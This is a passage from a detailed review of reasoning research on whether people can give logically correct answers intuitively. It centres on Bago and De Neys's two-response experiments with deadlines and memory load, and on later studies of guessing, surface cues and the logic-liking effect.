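These experiments give good evidence that time and working memory help people answer some conflict problems correctly. They provide less evidence about what produces the correct answers people still give when time or working memory is limited. In Lawson and colleagues' fast group, 52% of answers were correct, whereas random clicking would have produced about 24% on average. Guessing could account for nearly all the correct answers on the conjunction fallacy, but for far fewer on the other tasks. Probability matching is a partial exception, because a person who lazily clicks the same option ten times has an even chance of picking the right one.

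The fast group was asked to hurry but had no deadline, so some people in it may still have deliberated, if more briefly. This weakens De Neys's use of the 52% as evidence against exclusivity.

Many people may also have known the answer so well that they did not need to deliberate. At least a day before the main test, Lawson and colleagues asked participants easy questions that required the same rules, such as whether Sally's car is more likely to be green or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. In the control group, people who answered both easy questions about a rule correctly solved 68.5% of the matching bias problems, compared with 26.5% for people who got both wrong. This 42-point gap is about six times the drop in accuracy from hurrying, although people who know a rule probably differ from the others in many ways.

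Lawson and colleagues suggest that hurrying should hurt the performance only of people who know the relevant rule but have to work out how to apply it. Experts see the answer immediately, and people who don't know the rule can't use it anyway. On this view, a small effect could mean either that there are few people in the affected group or that the instruction failed to hurry them. Lawson and colleagues found signs that the fast instruction hurt performance more among people who knew the rule, but the result was not statistically conclusive.

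The difference test also can't show which answer came to mind first, because it compares different people. If we take the 7-point loss at face value, about one correct answer in nine in the control group depended on not hurrying. The people who gave those answers may have thought of the heuristic answer first and then corrected it, as in the default-interventionist model. They may instead have thought of both answers and needed time to choose, or thought of the correct one first and needed time to trust it. Hurrying would make correct answers rarer in all three cases.

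The loss is no evidence of the order for the other eight in nine. Lawson and colleagues had a fifth group answer each question twice, first quickly and then after reflection. The group got 50.7% of its first answers and 59.1% of its final answers right. These totals are consistent with anywhere from 17% to 86% of the correct final answers having followed a correct first answer. Finding the true figure requires pairing each person's first and final answers to the same problem.

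## Bago and De Neys's test of fast logical answers

The two-response method, which pairs first and final answers, began with a 2011 study by Valerie Thompson, Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook. They told people to first answer as quickly as possible with whatever came to mind.

Thompson and her colleagues also asked how right the first answer felt. *Instinct vs Reason*, a conference abstract on this feeling of rightness, describes an intuition as an answer plus a judgement about how right it is. Answers that come to mind quickly tend to feel more right.

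Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, asked whether the feeling that an answer is right depends on how quickly people think of it or how quickly they can enter it. In two experiments, they varied how long it took to enter a response and found no evidence that this affected either the feeling of rightness or the amount of reflection.

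In the 2011 study, people spent little time rethinking and hardly ever changed their answers. This fits the default-interventionist model when the final answer is heuristic, but is hard to reconcile with it when the final answer is correct. If 40% of final answers are correct and people change only 10% of their answers, corrections can account for at most 10 of those 40 percentage points, so at least three-quarters of the correct final answers must have been correct from the start.

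An answer given first isn't necessarily intuitive, because some people may have ignored the instruction to be quick and deliberated before giving it. Thompson and her colleagues tried to guard against this by asking people whether their first answer was really the first to come to mind, and dropping the rare trials where someone said no. Bago and De Neys don't think this is enough, since people may have little insight into which of their thoughts came first.

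People do ignore such instructions. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, a comparison of techniques, researchers asked people for a first answer to each of five questions within 5 seconds. They showed a running timer and a prompt to be quick, but didn't cut anyone off. On average only 23.6% of people kept to the limit, and the median response took 9 seconds. Some people may just have been reading, but 9 seconds is also long enough to think.

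The same doubt applies to a result from 2014, when Thompson and Johnson used the method with four kinds of reasoning problem. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) report in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* that people with higher IQ scores in that study did better on both their first and final answers, and they take this as a sign that able people have better intuitions. But able people may also be the ones who can deliberate before giving a "first" answer, and instructions alone can't separate the two explanations.

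### Early deadlines

A deadline is the obvious remedy, but it was hard to apply to the problems researchers were using. In 2012 Pennycook and Thompson used the two-response method with the long traditional base-rate problems. They set a 12-second limit, but when it passed, the text only changed colour. The base rates already influenced people's first estimates. When people revised an estimate on a conflict problem, they moved away from the base rates almost as often as towards them, which is odd if deliberation is meant to bring the base rates in.

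In *Rule-Based Reasoning Is Fast and Belief-Based Reasoning Can Be Slow*, Newman, Gibb and Thompson (2017) gave people what they call a challenging deadline for their first answer and unlimited time for their second. One experiment used base-rate problems, and the other used conditional inferences, which are arguments from an "if … then" statement. An example is "If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet. So it rained", which is invalid because someone may have washed the street. Newman and colleagues found that probability and logical validity influenced people's fast answers, and that beliefs influenced their slow ones. According to Bago and De Neys, people under the deadline were slightly more likely to accept valid conditional inferences than invalid ones, and the difference grew once they had time to reflect.

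Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite the same study as evidence that extra time may even make people more inclined to draw conclusions that fit their beliefs. Markovits, de Chantal and colleagues (2019), in *The development of fast and slow inferential responding*, replicated the basic result in adults with a different method, again finding that fast answers drew on both rules and beliefs. When they tested children aged 8 to 10, having less time changed the children's use of rules and beliefs in parallel, which they interpret as a sign that two processes develop side by side.

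These studies are evidence against the idea that logic always influences judgement late, but they leave two problems. The deadline may have been too lax to prevent deliberation. And a group that accepts valid arguments slightly more often than invalid ones shows some sensitivity to logic, but this doesn't mean its members give the correct answer when it conflicts with their beliefs. Bago and De Neys tried to address both problems.

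### Four experiments with different limits

Bago and De Neys recruited 419 people online, all native English speakers from the United States or Canada, and paid them 30 or 50 cents each. They ran four experiments, and nobody took part in more than one. Everyone got eight base-rate problems and eight syllogisms, and half of each type were conflict problems.

The four experiments differ mainly in how hard they make it to deliberate before the first answer. If some correct first answers come from quick deliberation, those answers should be rarer in the stricter experiments.

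A base-rate trial in the deadline experiment went as follows:

1. After a small cross, a sentence named the two groups, for example clowns and accountants.
2. Two seconds later, a second sentence gave one trait of a randomly drawn person, such as "funny".
3. After another two seconds, the numbers appeared (say, 995 accountants and 5 clowns) together with the question and the two possible answers. The 3 seconds started here.
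4. After 2 of the 3 seconds the background turned yellow as a warning. A person who hadn't clicked by the end got a message to be faster next time.
5. The person typed a number from 0 to 100 for how confident they were in the answer.
6. The whole problem came back with no time limit, and the person gave a final answer and a second confidence rating.

Bago and De Neys also presented the syllogisms in stages, showing the two premises one after the other and then the conclusion with the question. In the base-rate problems, they showed the numbers with the question so that people couldn't start solving the problem early. With the syllogisms, though, a quick reasoner had a few seconds with the premises before the timing started.

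Bago and De Neys based the 3-second limit on a reading pretest, rounding up from the average times that 52 people took to read a base-rate problem (2.92 seconds) and a syllogism (2.62 seconds). The pretest ended with a few easy questions to check that people had read the text, such as which of four conclusions had not appeared. People answered 94% of these correctly, and for each task Bago and De Neys kept only those who had made no mistakes on that task's questions.

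The cognitive load was a four-dot pattern like the one in De Neys's 2006 experiment. People saw it for 2 seconds before each problem, had to remember it while they gave their first answer and rated their confidence, and then had to pick it out from four patterns. In Experiment 3 the load ended there, before they gave their final answer. In Experiment 4, which also had the 3-second deadline, they had to remember the dots until they had given their final answer too.

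Bago and De Neys dropped every trial in which a participant missed the deadline or picked the wrong pattern. The table shows the design and the main result, which is the share of conflict trials on which the first and final answers were both correct (coded 11).

| Experiment | People | Condition for the first answer | Trials dropped | 11, base rates | 11, syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Instruction to be quick | – | 27% | 35% |
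| 2 | 104 | 3-second deadline | 12% | 25% | 39% |
| 3 | 99 | Dot pattern | 11% | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 115 | Deadline and dot pattern | 17% | 33% | 50% |

(The article prints 38.8% for base rates in Experiment 3, but its own count, 122 of 341 trials, comes to 35.8%.)

### Which answer came first

There are four possible codes for a pair of answers, with the first answer on the left and 1 for a correct one. The default-interventionist model leads one to expect two of them on conflict problems. Either a person gives the heuristic answer and keeps it (00), or gives it and then corrects it (01). A correct first answer, whether the person keeps it (11) or abandons it (10), should hardly occur. Averaged over the four experiments, the shares were:

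| Conflict problems | 11 | 00 | 10 | 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 30% | 56.7% | 3.2% | 10.1% |
| Syllogisms | 42.3% | 48.1% | 3.6% | 6% |

The two expected codes account for 67% of the base-rate trials and 54% of the syllogism trials, so the model is right that most first answers are heuristic. It does much worse at explaining where correct answers come from, since 74.8% of the correct final answers on base-rate problems and 87.6% on syllogisms were already correct at the first attempt.

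People who first gave the heuristic answer switched to the correct one on only 15% of base-rate problems and 11% of syllogisms, while those who first gave the correct answer abandoned it on 10% and 8%. Time to think therefore raised accuracy only slightly, from 33% to 40% on the base-rate problems and from 46% to 48% on the syllogisms.

Asking for a quick answer first could change the final one, for example because people don't like to contradict themselves. Bago and De Neys note that final accuracy was roughly what earlier researchers had found when they asked only once. Final accuracy on no-conflict problems was 94% for base rates and 77% for syllogisms. The syllogism figure is low for problems in which belief and logic agree, which suggests that people answered the syllogisms rather carelessly.

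A more serious worry is that many people probably didn't use the extra time for their second answer, since they earned at most 50 cents for about 20 minutes' work. Bago and De Neys also found that people who had faced a deadline on the first answer gave their final answer somewhat faster, although that answer had no deadline. Both would make corrections look rarer than they could be. But the main result would largely hold even if people had corrected twice as many of their heuristic answers. About 60% of the correct final answers on base-rate problems, and 78% on syllogisms, would still have been correct from the start.

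### Did the deadline and the load make a difference?

Neither the deadline nor the memory load lowered the share of "11" responses, in which both the initial and final answers were correct. If anything, the share rose when people had to remember a dot pattern. It differed significantly between experiments on the syllogisms (p = 0.007) but not on the base-rate problems (p = 0.083).

The 11 share was higher in Experiment 4 than in Experiment 1, by 6 percentage points on base-rate problems and 15 on syllogisms. Most people answered their conflict problems consistently, so four answers from one person give little more information than one. If we cautiously count each person once, the difference between the two experiments has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. A real fall of more than 6 or 7 points is therefore unlikely on the base-rate problems, and any fall at all is unlikely on the syllogisms.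 Strict exclusivity would have needed a far larger fall.

The dropped trials don't make exclusivity tenable either. Even if none of them would have been an 11, the share of 11s in Experiment 4 would be 28% on base-rate problems and 41% on syllogisms, no lower than in Experiment 1. The worst case is roughly Experiment 2, where the shares would be 22% and 33%, slightly lower than in Experiment 1.

The rise under load is harder to explain, since remembering a dot pattern should not improve reasoning. Each experiment had different participants, so the groups may have differed in ability. Excluding trials with a wrongly remembered pattern may also have removed more trials from weaker reasoners, who perhaps struggled with both tasks. Or the load may have made more people guess, which raises accuracy on problems that most people get wrong. Bago and De Neys reject guessing as a general explanation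 for the 11 answers, mainly because people did far better on the no-conflict problems, where 11 answers made up about 90% of the base-rate trials and 73% of the syllogism trials.

The results also appear to conflict with De Neys's 2006 experiment, in which students were less accurate on conflict syllogisms when they had to remember dots. Students without a load in that experiment could take as long as they wanted, so the load had some deliberation to disrupt. Participants in Bago and De Neys's Experiment 1 had already been told not to deliberate, and if they obeyed, a load had little left to disrupt. On this reading, the gap between first and final answers is the better measure of what deliberation adds. That gap was 2 points on syllogisms, considerably less than the accuracy De Neys's students lost under load, so the two results are still not fully reconciled.

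### The same people tend to be right

Bago and De Neys calculated the share of each person's conflict problems that fell under that person's most frequent code. The average share was 85% for base-rate problems and 74% for syllogisms. About 60% of people had the same code on every conflict base-rate problem, and about 35% had the same code on every conflict syllogism.

Given this consistency, the averages are better read as describing different groups of people. Somewhat under a third usually got the base-rate problems right at once, more than half usually got them wrong twice, and a small number tended to correct themselves. A 30% share of 11 answers therefore does not mean that a typical person has a 30% chance of a correct intuition on the next problem. If so, biased and unbiased reasoners already differ within the first 3 seconds. Pure guessing also becomes less plausible, since random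 clicking would not produce such consistent answers.

But the consistency can't show what the reliable people based their answers on. Someone who always chose the larger group would be correct on every conflict base-rate problem without considering probability.

### Response times and confidence

People coded 11 did not take noticeably longer over their first answer than those who gave the heuristic answer, although they should have if they had deliberated before their first click. Averaged over tasks and experiments, first answers took less than 3 seconds for all four codes. Only people coded 10, who started with the correct answer and then dropped it, were slower, and that difference was reliable only for the syllogisms.

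The comparison is most useful in Experiments 1 and 3, which had no deadline. In the two deadline experiments, recorded times could not exceed 3 seconds, which means people who deliberated could not take much longer than those who did not. People took longer without a deadline, so the deadline did make them hurry. Yet Bago and De Neys found no sign that the pattern across the four codes depended on the experiment.

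People took longer to give a final answer when they changed their minds, in either direction. They had also rated their confidence in their first answer about 15 points lower than people who kept theirs. Those who kept their answer were very confident, and the 00 group was as confident as the 11 group. Thompson and her colleagues found the same thing in 2011, and it fits the default-interventionist model well.

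The exception was Experiment 3, where people had to remember the dots but had no deadline. On its base-rate problems, those who later changed their answers were only 5 points less confident at first, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Bago and De Neys also used confidence ratings to test whether people had both answers in mind at once. If people who got the boxer problem right never felt drawn to the stereotype, and people who got it wrong never noticed the numbers, a conflict problem would feel no different to them from a no-conflict problem. Bago and De Neys therefore compared people's confidence in their first answers on conflict problems with their confidence on no-conflict problems they had got right twice.

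People with 11 answers were less confident on the conflict problems, by 6.6 points for base rates and 4.8 for syllogisms, which suggests that they felt some pull from the heuristic answer. People with 00 answers were 5.6 points less confident on the base-rate problems, but their drop on the syllogisms was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). The drop was far larger in the 10 group, at 20.6 points for base rates and 24.5 for syllogisms. The 01 group also showed a marked drop in nearly every experiment.

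Bago and De Neys conclude that people generally have two competing intuitions on a conflict problem. They also suggest, tentatively, that those who feel the conflict more strongly are the ones who change their answers. The evidence is good for people who answered correctly and for those who changed their minds. It is weaker for the largest group, the people who gave the heuristic answer twice, who showed a 6-point drop on one task and an uncertain drop on the other. Bago and De Neys also looked for signs of conflict in response times, but found the data too noisy to analyse.

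The confidence ratings are also less secure evidence about intuition than the answers, because the 3-second limit applied only to the click on an answer and not to the rating that followed. A person who clicked "boxer" after 2.5 seconds could have noticed the 995 engineers while typing a confidence rating. In Experiments 3 and 4, people still had to remember the dots at that point, which makes deliberation less likely.

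### What Bago and De Neys claim

Bago and De Neys mainly claim that people can give the correct answer to a conflict problem intuitively. They distinguish this from running through a proof or a probability calculation very quickly. They argue that the quick answer and the considered one may be the same, even though different processes produce them.

Bago and De Neys explain this with an analogy from memory research. After studying a list of ten names, you might be unable to recall "Dave" but may well recognise it if asked whether it was on the list. A fast correct answer could similarly come from something like recognition. A person who sees the numbers 995 and 5 would sense that the stereotype is a doubtful guide, because a stored principle has become active, but couldn't name or defend that principle. Bago and De Neys therefore think it unlikely that people could justify their first answers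 without further Type 2 thinking. They did not test this prediction, since participants in the four experiments never had to justify their answers.

Bago and De Neys cite 2016 work by Dries Trippas and others as support for an automatic grasp of logic. Without mentioning reasoning, the researchers asked people how much they liked the conclusion of an argument, or how bright it looked on the screen. People rated valid conclusions higher than invalid ones. The proposed explanation is that valid conclusions are easier to process, and that people mistake this ease for liking or brightness. This makes the recognition idea more believable, but a slight preference for valid conclusions falls far short of picking the correct answer when a stereotype suggests another one.

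Bago and De Neys also admit that they designed the tasks to make fast logical answers as likely as possible. The texts were short, and people only had to click on one of two answers. Bago and De Neys expect that Type 1 processing could not produce the conclusion of a syllogism from scratch. They argue that typing or speaking a conclusion may itself need controlled attention, so a task that required this could not measure pure intuition. They add that the problems can't have been too easy, since most people failed them even with unlimited time. Both points are fair, but the claim is still limited to recognising a correct answer that is already on the screen.

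Bago and De Neys accept part of the default-interventionist model. They agree that people start with Type 1 processing and turn to Type 2 later, if at all, and they count the many 00 answers and the few 01 answers as evidence for the model. They add that the first stage includes some elementary logic, and that the stronger of the logical and heuristic intuitions becomes the first answer. They allow that the model's defenders might accept this addition, which would leave only exclusivity in dispute.

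Bago and De Neys also make a bolder methodological claim. Because the deadline and the load made so little difference, they say researchers can reasonably assume that people in a two-response study answer intuitively at first when simply told to. That may be true of problems that take 3 seconds to read, but it is hard to extend to longer ones, because so few people kept to a 5-second limit when nobody enforced it.

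## Whether fast correct answers are guesses, surface cues or logic

A person can click on "engineer" within 3 seconds without any sense of probability. They may have clicked at random, done some of the thinking before the 3 seconds began, or reacted to a feature that happens to point to the correct answer, such as the larger number. Bago and De Neys argued against guessing as an explanation and took steps to prevent early deliberation. Most of the later dispute is about surface features.

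### Guessing

With two options, a guesser is right half the time on any kind of problem. The no-conflict problems therefore indicate how much people could have guessed, because belief and logic both favour the correct answer there. Bago and De Neys did not turn this into an estimate, but their figures allow one. First answers were wrong on 8.1% of the no-conflict base-rate problems and 22.7% of the no-conflict syllogisms. If all those errors were coin-flip guesses, an equal number of guesses came out right, so people guessed on 16.2% of the base-rate problems and 45.4% of the syllogisms. Suppose they guessed just as often on the conflict problems:

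| Conflict problems | Base rates | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 33.2% | 45.9% |
| Lucky guesses, on this estimate | 8.1 points | 22.7 points |
| Remainder | 25.1 points | 23.2 points |

On these assumptions, guessing could account for about a quarter of the correct first answers to base-rate problems and half of those to syllogisms.

People's first answer was the stereotyped group 91.9% of the time when that group was the larger one and 66.8% of the time when it was the smaller one, a difference of 25.1 points. People also accepted valid syllogisms about 23 points more often than invalid ones. Guessing can't produce such a gap, because someone who guesses accepts valid and invalid arguments equally often, as does someone who says yes to everything. However much people guessed, their first answers depended on the sizes of the groups and the form of the argument.

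One puzzle in these data is that correct first answers to conflict syllogisms became more common when people had to remember dots. If the dots had only made people guess more, the gap between valid and invalid syllogisms would have shrunk. Instead, it was larger in the experiment with both dots and a deadline (26 points) than in the one with neither (17 points).

The estimate of guessing could be too high or too low. It is probably too high for the syllogisms, because people repeated most of their no-conflict errors (17.9 of the 22.7 percentage points) when they had unlimited time. Those repeated errors look more like a settled habit or misunderstanding than hurried guesses. The estimate would be too low if people guess more often when two answers seem appealing. But to get all their correct first answers by guessing, people would have had to guess on 66% of the conflict base-rate problems,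 four times the no-conflict rate, and on 92% of the conflict syllogisms, twice the no-conflict rate.

Bago and De Neys replied to the guessing explanation partly by pointing out that people were consistent. The strength of that reply depends on how consistent a guesser would look. Someone who tossed a coin on each of the four conflict problems, and kept each answer the second time, would have the same code on all four about one time in eight. On average, 69% of that person's answers would fall under the most frequent code. On the base-rate problems, the observed figures were 60% of people and 85% of answers, far above coin-tossing. On the syllogisms they were 35% and 74%, so the average was only 5 points higher than a coin-tosser's. Two of the conflict syllogisms were valid and two invalid, so someone who always said yes would get two right and look just as inconsistent as a guesser.

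### Lower confidence as a sign of conflict

Bago and De Neys also replied that guessers should feel unsure, whereas people who gave the same answer twice were very confident. This is a good argument against the idea that most people guessed. However, high average confidence can hide a minority of guessers, and even a minority affects the evidence that people feel torn between two intuitions.

That evidence is the drop in confidence on conflict problems, which was 6.6 points for people who got a base-rate problem right both times. But correct answers to conflict problems are rarer, so lucky guesses make up a larger share of them. On the estimate above, guesses would be 24% of the correct first answers to conflict base-rate problems (8.1 of 33.2 points) and 9% of those to no-conflict ones (8.1 of 91.9). If people rated their guesses 40 points lower than their other answers (an invented figure),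 this alone would make average confidence about 6 points lower on conflict problems than on no-conflict ones. The real contribution is probably smaller, since Bago and De Neys's statistical model allowed for people who are unsure about everything.

The same objection barely weakens the evidence about people who gave the heuristic answer. Guesses would make up about 12% of the wrong first answers to conflict base-rate problems, close to the 9% in the comparison group, and would explain only about 1 point of the 5.6-point drop in confidence. So on the base-rate problems, people who chose the stereotype probably sensed that something was wrong.

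Other researchers have found similar signs when asking for a single answer. Bago and De Neys note that people who give the heuristic answer to a conflict problem often take longer and feel less confident than on a no-conflict problem. In the original 2011 two-response study, Thompson and her colleagues found the lower confidence in first answers but not the slowing. Bago and De Neys suggest that forcing people to answer fast may have hidden the slowing.

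### Thinking before the clock starts

In the syllogism task, the premises appeared one after the other over 4 seconds before the 3-second limit began. People therefore had up to 7 seconds to answer after seeing the first premise, and could combine the premises before the limit began. For example, a person who has read "All dogs have four legs" and "Puppies are dogs" can work out that puppies have four legs, and then only has to check that the conclusion matches.

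Participants could also have worked out the correct answer more easily, from the second premise. Bago and De Neys made valid arguments invalid by swapping the second premise with the conclusion. If the second premise put something into the category named in the first sentence ("Roses are flowers"), the conclusion would be valid. If it only repeated the property ("Roses need water"), the conclusion would be invalid. A participant who noticed this could have decided before the response clock started.

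The memory load guards against early deliberation better than the deadline does here. The dots appeared before the first premise, so people had to remember them throughout the 4 seconds and while answering. Correct first answers to the syllogisms were no rarer in the two experiments with dots than in those without. Early deliberation could explain these answers only if people could combine premises while remembering four scattered dots.

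In the base-rate task, the numbers appeared only with the question, so people could only form the stereotype beforehand. This gave the heuristic answer an advantage, which makes it more notable that a third of the first answers were correct. It also makes early deliberation a weak explanation for these correct answers. A simple preference for the larger number is plausible, because the numbers were the newest information on the screen and a glance at 995 and 5 is enough to find the larger group.

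### Judging belief while reacting to logic

Experimenters can look for intuitive logic by asking people to ignore whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In 2011, Handley, Newstead and Trippas asked people to judge only whether a conclusion was believable. According to Bago and De Neys, people took longer and made more errors when its believability conflicted with its validity. If logical analysis were always slower than judging believability, it should have come too late to interfere.

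Purcell, Roberts and colleagues repeated this in *Eye movements, pupil dilation, and conflict detection in reasoning*, tracking the eyes of 38 students as they judged 96 arguments. When belief and logic clashed, students answered less accurately and more slowly (1.16 seconds against 1.00). They also looked back and forth more between the conclusion and the answer options, and their pupils widened for most types of problem. These effects appeared whether the students were judging validity or believability.

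However, Purcell and colleagues showed each sentence of an argument for 3 seconds and told students which judgement to make only after the last one. The students therefore had 9 seconds with the argument and good reason to prepare both judgements. The results show that validity affected judgements of belief, but they don't show that people worked out the validity intuitively.

Purcell and colleagues also cite 2017 work by Trippas and others, in which the interference depended on how hard the argument was. With the simplest "if … then" arguments, a clash between belief and validity lowered accuracy by 30 points when people judged belief and by 24 when they judged validity. With the hardest syllogisms, the figures were 9 and 21. This pattern fits a model that Handley and Trippas proposed in 2015, in which the two judgements run in parallel and the one that finishes first interferes with the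 other.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, applied the method to base rates. They asked young adults to estimate the probability that a person belonged to one of two groups, either from their beliefs about the world or from the statistics. When people were told to go by belief, the probability they gave to the stereotyped group still depended on the numbers:

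| Base rates | Participants | Stereotyped group larger | Stereotyped group smaller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 995 to 5 | 45 | 84% | 65% | 19 points |
| About 700 to 300 | 41 | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| About 70 to 30 | 45 | 71% | 61% | 9 points |

Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in estimates that the clash accounts for once other effects are set aside, was 0.59, 0.36 and 0.45 in the three experiments. In the third, people answered all the belief questions in one block and all the statistics questions in another, so switching between instructions can't explain that result.

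People seem to have responded to the ratio between the groups. The shift halved when the groups became less lopsided, and it was the same for 700 to 300 as for 70 to 30. Someone who noticed only which group was larger should have shifted by about the same amount in every row. The comparison with the first row is imperfect, because Zhu and colleagues used different participants in each experiment and gave the instruction before the problem only in the first experiment.

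Zhu and colleagues set no deadline. People saw the numbers for 2 seconds and then took 6 to 8 seconds on average to answer. That leaves time for deliberation, and they recommend adding time pressure and cognitive load in future studies. People also had to give a probability, so some may reasonably have thought that their beliefs should take the numbers into account.

### Wording that goes with validity

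Valid and invalid arguments usually differ in more than their validity. These other differences can matter, as they do for the logic-liking effect, in which people like a sentence more when it follows logically from the sentences before it. Morsanyi and Handley reported the effect in 2012, in *Logic feels so good-I like it!* Singmann, Klauer and Kellen replicated it in *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, but it disappeared once they controlled for a confound in the materials.

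In *Logic Brightens My Day*, Trippas, Handley and colleagues then assigned contents to valid and invalid arguments at random for each of 42 students, and valid conclusions again got higher liking ratings. The students saw each premise for 2 seconds and rated the conclusion from 1 (dislike very much) to 6 (like very much). For "if … then" arguments, valid conclusions averaged 4.1 and invalid ones 2.8. Across all argument types, ratings of valid and invalid conclusions differed by 0.89 standard units, slightly more than the 0.85 between believable and unbelievable ones.

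In two further experiments, with 48 students and 74 members of the public, Trippas and colleagues asked people to rate how bright the text was. People rated valid conclusions as brighter than invalid ones, by 0.24 units in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second. A real difference in brightness had an effect of 0.68 in the first. People have no reason to use logic when judging brightness, so Trippas and colleagues inferred that they were not aware of its influence.

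But their invalid conclusions were unusual. In the roses argument, the conclusion doesn't follow but could be true, whereas every invalid conclusion in these experiments contradicted its premises. The invalid conclusions also differed in wording, as Meyer-Grant, Cruz and colleagues, in *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?*, pointed out. To separate validity from wording, they added arguments that are invalid but sound like valid ones. Take the rule "If a child is laughing, then it is happy", with "sad" and "crying" as the opposites:

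| Argument after the rule | Does it follow? | Does the wording match the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The child is laughing, so it is happy | Yes | Yes |
| The child is happy, so it is laughing | No, but it could be true | Yes |
| The child is happy, so it is crying | No, but it could be true | No |
| The child is laughing, so it is sad | No, it contradicts the premises | No |

The wording matches when the second premise and the conclusion keep the rule's pairing, so that laughing goes with happy and crying with sad. Psychologists call the influence of such matches an atmosphere effect.

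In the first of five experiments, 52 people each rated 128 conclusions on the same six-point scale. They liked valid conclusions 0.45 points more than contradictory ones, which replicates the original effect. But they liked valid conclusions no more than invalid ones with matching wording (difference −0.03, margin of error about 0.1). Among conclusions that didn't follow but could be true, they preferred those with matching wording by 0.65 points. So the effect seems to come from the wording, and any contribution from validity must be much smaller.

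Meyer-Grant and colleagues also doubt that the ratings were intuitive. People who see two premises before every sentence they rate may assume that the premises matter, and use the wording as an easy sign of whether the conclusion is correct. Purcell and colleagues report that the liking effect is stronger in people who say they use logic and in people with higher cognitive ability, and that a memory load changes its size. All three findings are consistent with the judgement being partly deliberate.

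Hayes, Stephens and colleagues, in *Always look on the bright side of logic?*, explain the brightness effect as a competition between signals. People look for a difference in brightness, as instructed, and logic influences their ratings when that difference is hard to see. Purcell and colleagues report that the effect appears only when the difference is hard to see. Trippas and colleagues' materials fit this explanation, because the two shades of text were nearly identical and the instructions warned people that they would sometimes have to guess.

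The 2011 experiment on belief judgements faces a similar objection, partly from one of the people who ran it. In *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues (2022) report three experiments in which 113, 137 and 254 participants judged either validity or believability. The premises proved or ruled out some conclusions and left others merely possible. Some arguments of the second kind were strong ("pseudovalid") and some were weak. Pseudovalidity interfered with judgements of belief as much as real validity did. Ghasemi and colleagues accept that people draw such inferences intuitively, but conclude that people respond to structural features that happen to go with validity.

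The mismatch Meyer-Grant and colleagues describe can't have produced the 23-point gap in acceptance between Bago and De Neys's valid and invalid syllogisms, because both kinds used only affirmative sentences. Their invalid conclusions could also be true, as in "Roses are flowers". But people could have accepted conclusions that echoed the first sentence. In the valid arguments, the conclusion ended with the same words as the first sentence ("All flowers need water … Roses need water"), and in the invalid ones it did not ("Roses are flowers"). Meyer-Grant and colleagues note a similar flaw in some of Morsanyi and Handley's syllogisms, where the order of the terms differed between valid and invalid arguments.

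### Base rates that have no bearing on the answer

In base-rate problems, the most obvious cue is the larger number. Making that number irrelevant tests whether people use it sensibly. Ferreira, Soro and colleagues (2022), in *When Type 2 Processing Misfires*, did this by adding a sentence. In one problem, a study has 996 women and 4 men, but the researchers interviewed equal numbers of each in the first week, and Jo was interviewed that week. Jo is studying engineering and likes to go cruising with friends, loud music and beer. Without the description, Jo is as likely to be a man as a woman, so the 996 is irrelevant and the description makes "man" the better answer.

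In the first experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, 86 psychology students read 15 problems at their own pace. The base rates were relevant and conflicted with the stereotype in five problems, were relevant and agreed with it in another five, and were irrelevant in the rest. Across four experiments, people showed signs of conflict, such as slower answers, both on the ordinary conflict problems and on those with irrelevant base rates. The researchers conclude that people often use base rates that have no bearing on the question.

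These results weaken the usual interpretation of conflict detection. A person who hesitates over the boxer problem may have a sense of probability, or may only have noticed a large number that points the other way. Some of Ferreira and colleagues' participants may easily have missed the significance of the extra sentence, but even that would mean that people can hesitate without understanding when base rates apply. Given these results and Zhu and colleagues' findings, people are most likely sensitive to how lopsided the numbers are, but not reliably to whether the numbers are relevant.

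Ferreira and colleagues present this as an error of Type 2 thinking, in which people deliberately apply a rule where it doesn't belong. They also predicted that irrelevant base rates would trigger inaccurate logical intuitions. Participants read at their own pace, so the experiment can't show whether they applied the rule deliberately or followed such an intuition.

### What it means to call an intuition logical

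An intuition is logical in the weakest sense if it gives the correct answer according to logic or probability theory. Many of the first answers that Bago and De Neys recorded were logical in this sense. In a stronger sense, the intuition must also depend on whatever makes the answer correct, so that it changes when the validity of an argument changes but not when only the wording does. The liking ratings, the belief judgements and the signs of conflict over irrelevant base rates did not meet this stronger standard.

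The two senses can be hard to tell apart because some surface cues are exact. A whole number is divisible by 5 if and only if its last digit is 0 or 5, so checking only the last digit always gives the right answer. Similarly, a person can check whether the second premise puts roses among the flowers just by looking at the wording, and this check is a correct test for arguments of this form. The matching wording in the liking experiments is not an exact cue, since it gives the wrong answer for "The child is happy, so it is laughing".

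De Neys and others suggest that logical intuitions arise because simple logical rules become automatic through years of practice. Even this explanation implies that people rely on cues, because something recognisable in the problem has to trigger the rule. If it is right, people will sometimes apply a rule to a problem that has the cue but doesn't fit the rule. The important question is then how reliable the cue is, and an experimenter can find out only by including problems on which it fails.

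The experiments differ in which explanations they test:

| Evidence | Counts against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bago and De Neys: people chose differently on conflict and no-conflict problems | Guessing as the main source of correct first answers | Whether people used logic or a cue |
| Bago and De Neys: dots to remember while the premises appeared | Working out the syllogism before the clock started | Which feature of the argument people used |
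| Zhu and colleagues: the effect of base rates depended on their ratio | A bare habit of favouring the larger group | Whether people deliberated |
| Meyer-Grant and colleagues: invalid arguments with matching wording | Validity as the source of the liking effect | Whether people sense validity when asked about it |
| Ghasemi and colleagues: strong but invalid arguments | Interference that only real validity can cause | Whether a cue explains answers given under a deadline |
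| Ferreira and colleagues: irrelevant base rates | Hesitation as proof of sound statistical thinking | Whether people misused the numbers intuitively or deliberately |

Even if the surface-cue findings are right and people choose "engineer" because 995 is the larger number, exclusivity is still false, because they are giving the correct answer without deliberation. The findings do support the view, long accepted by traditional dual-process theorists, that Type 1 processing can produce the correct answer for the wrong reason.

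## Harder problems and other ways of finding which answer came first

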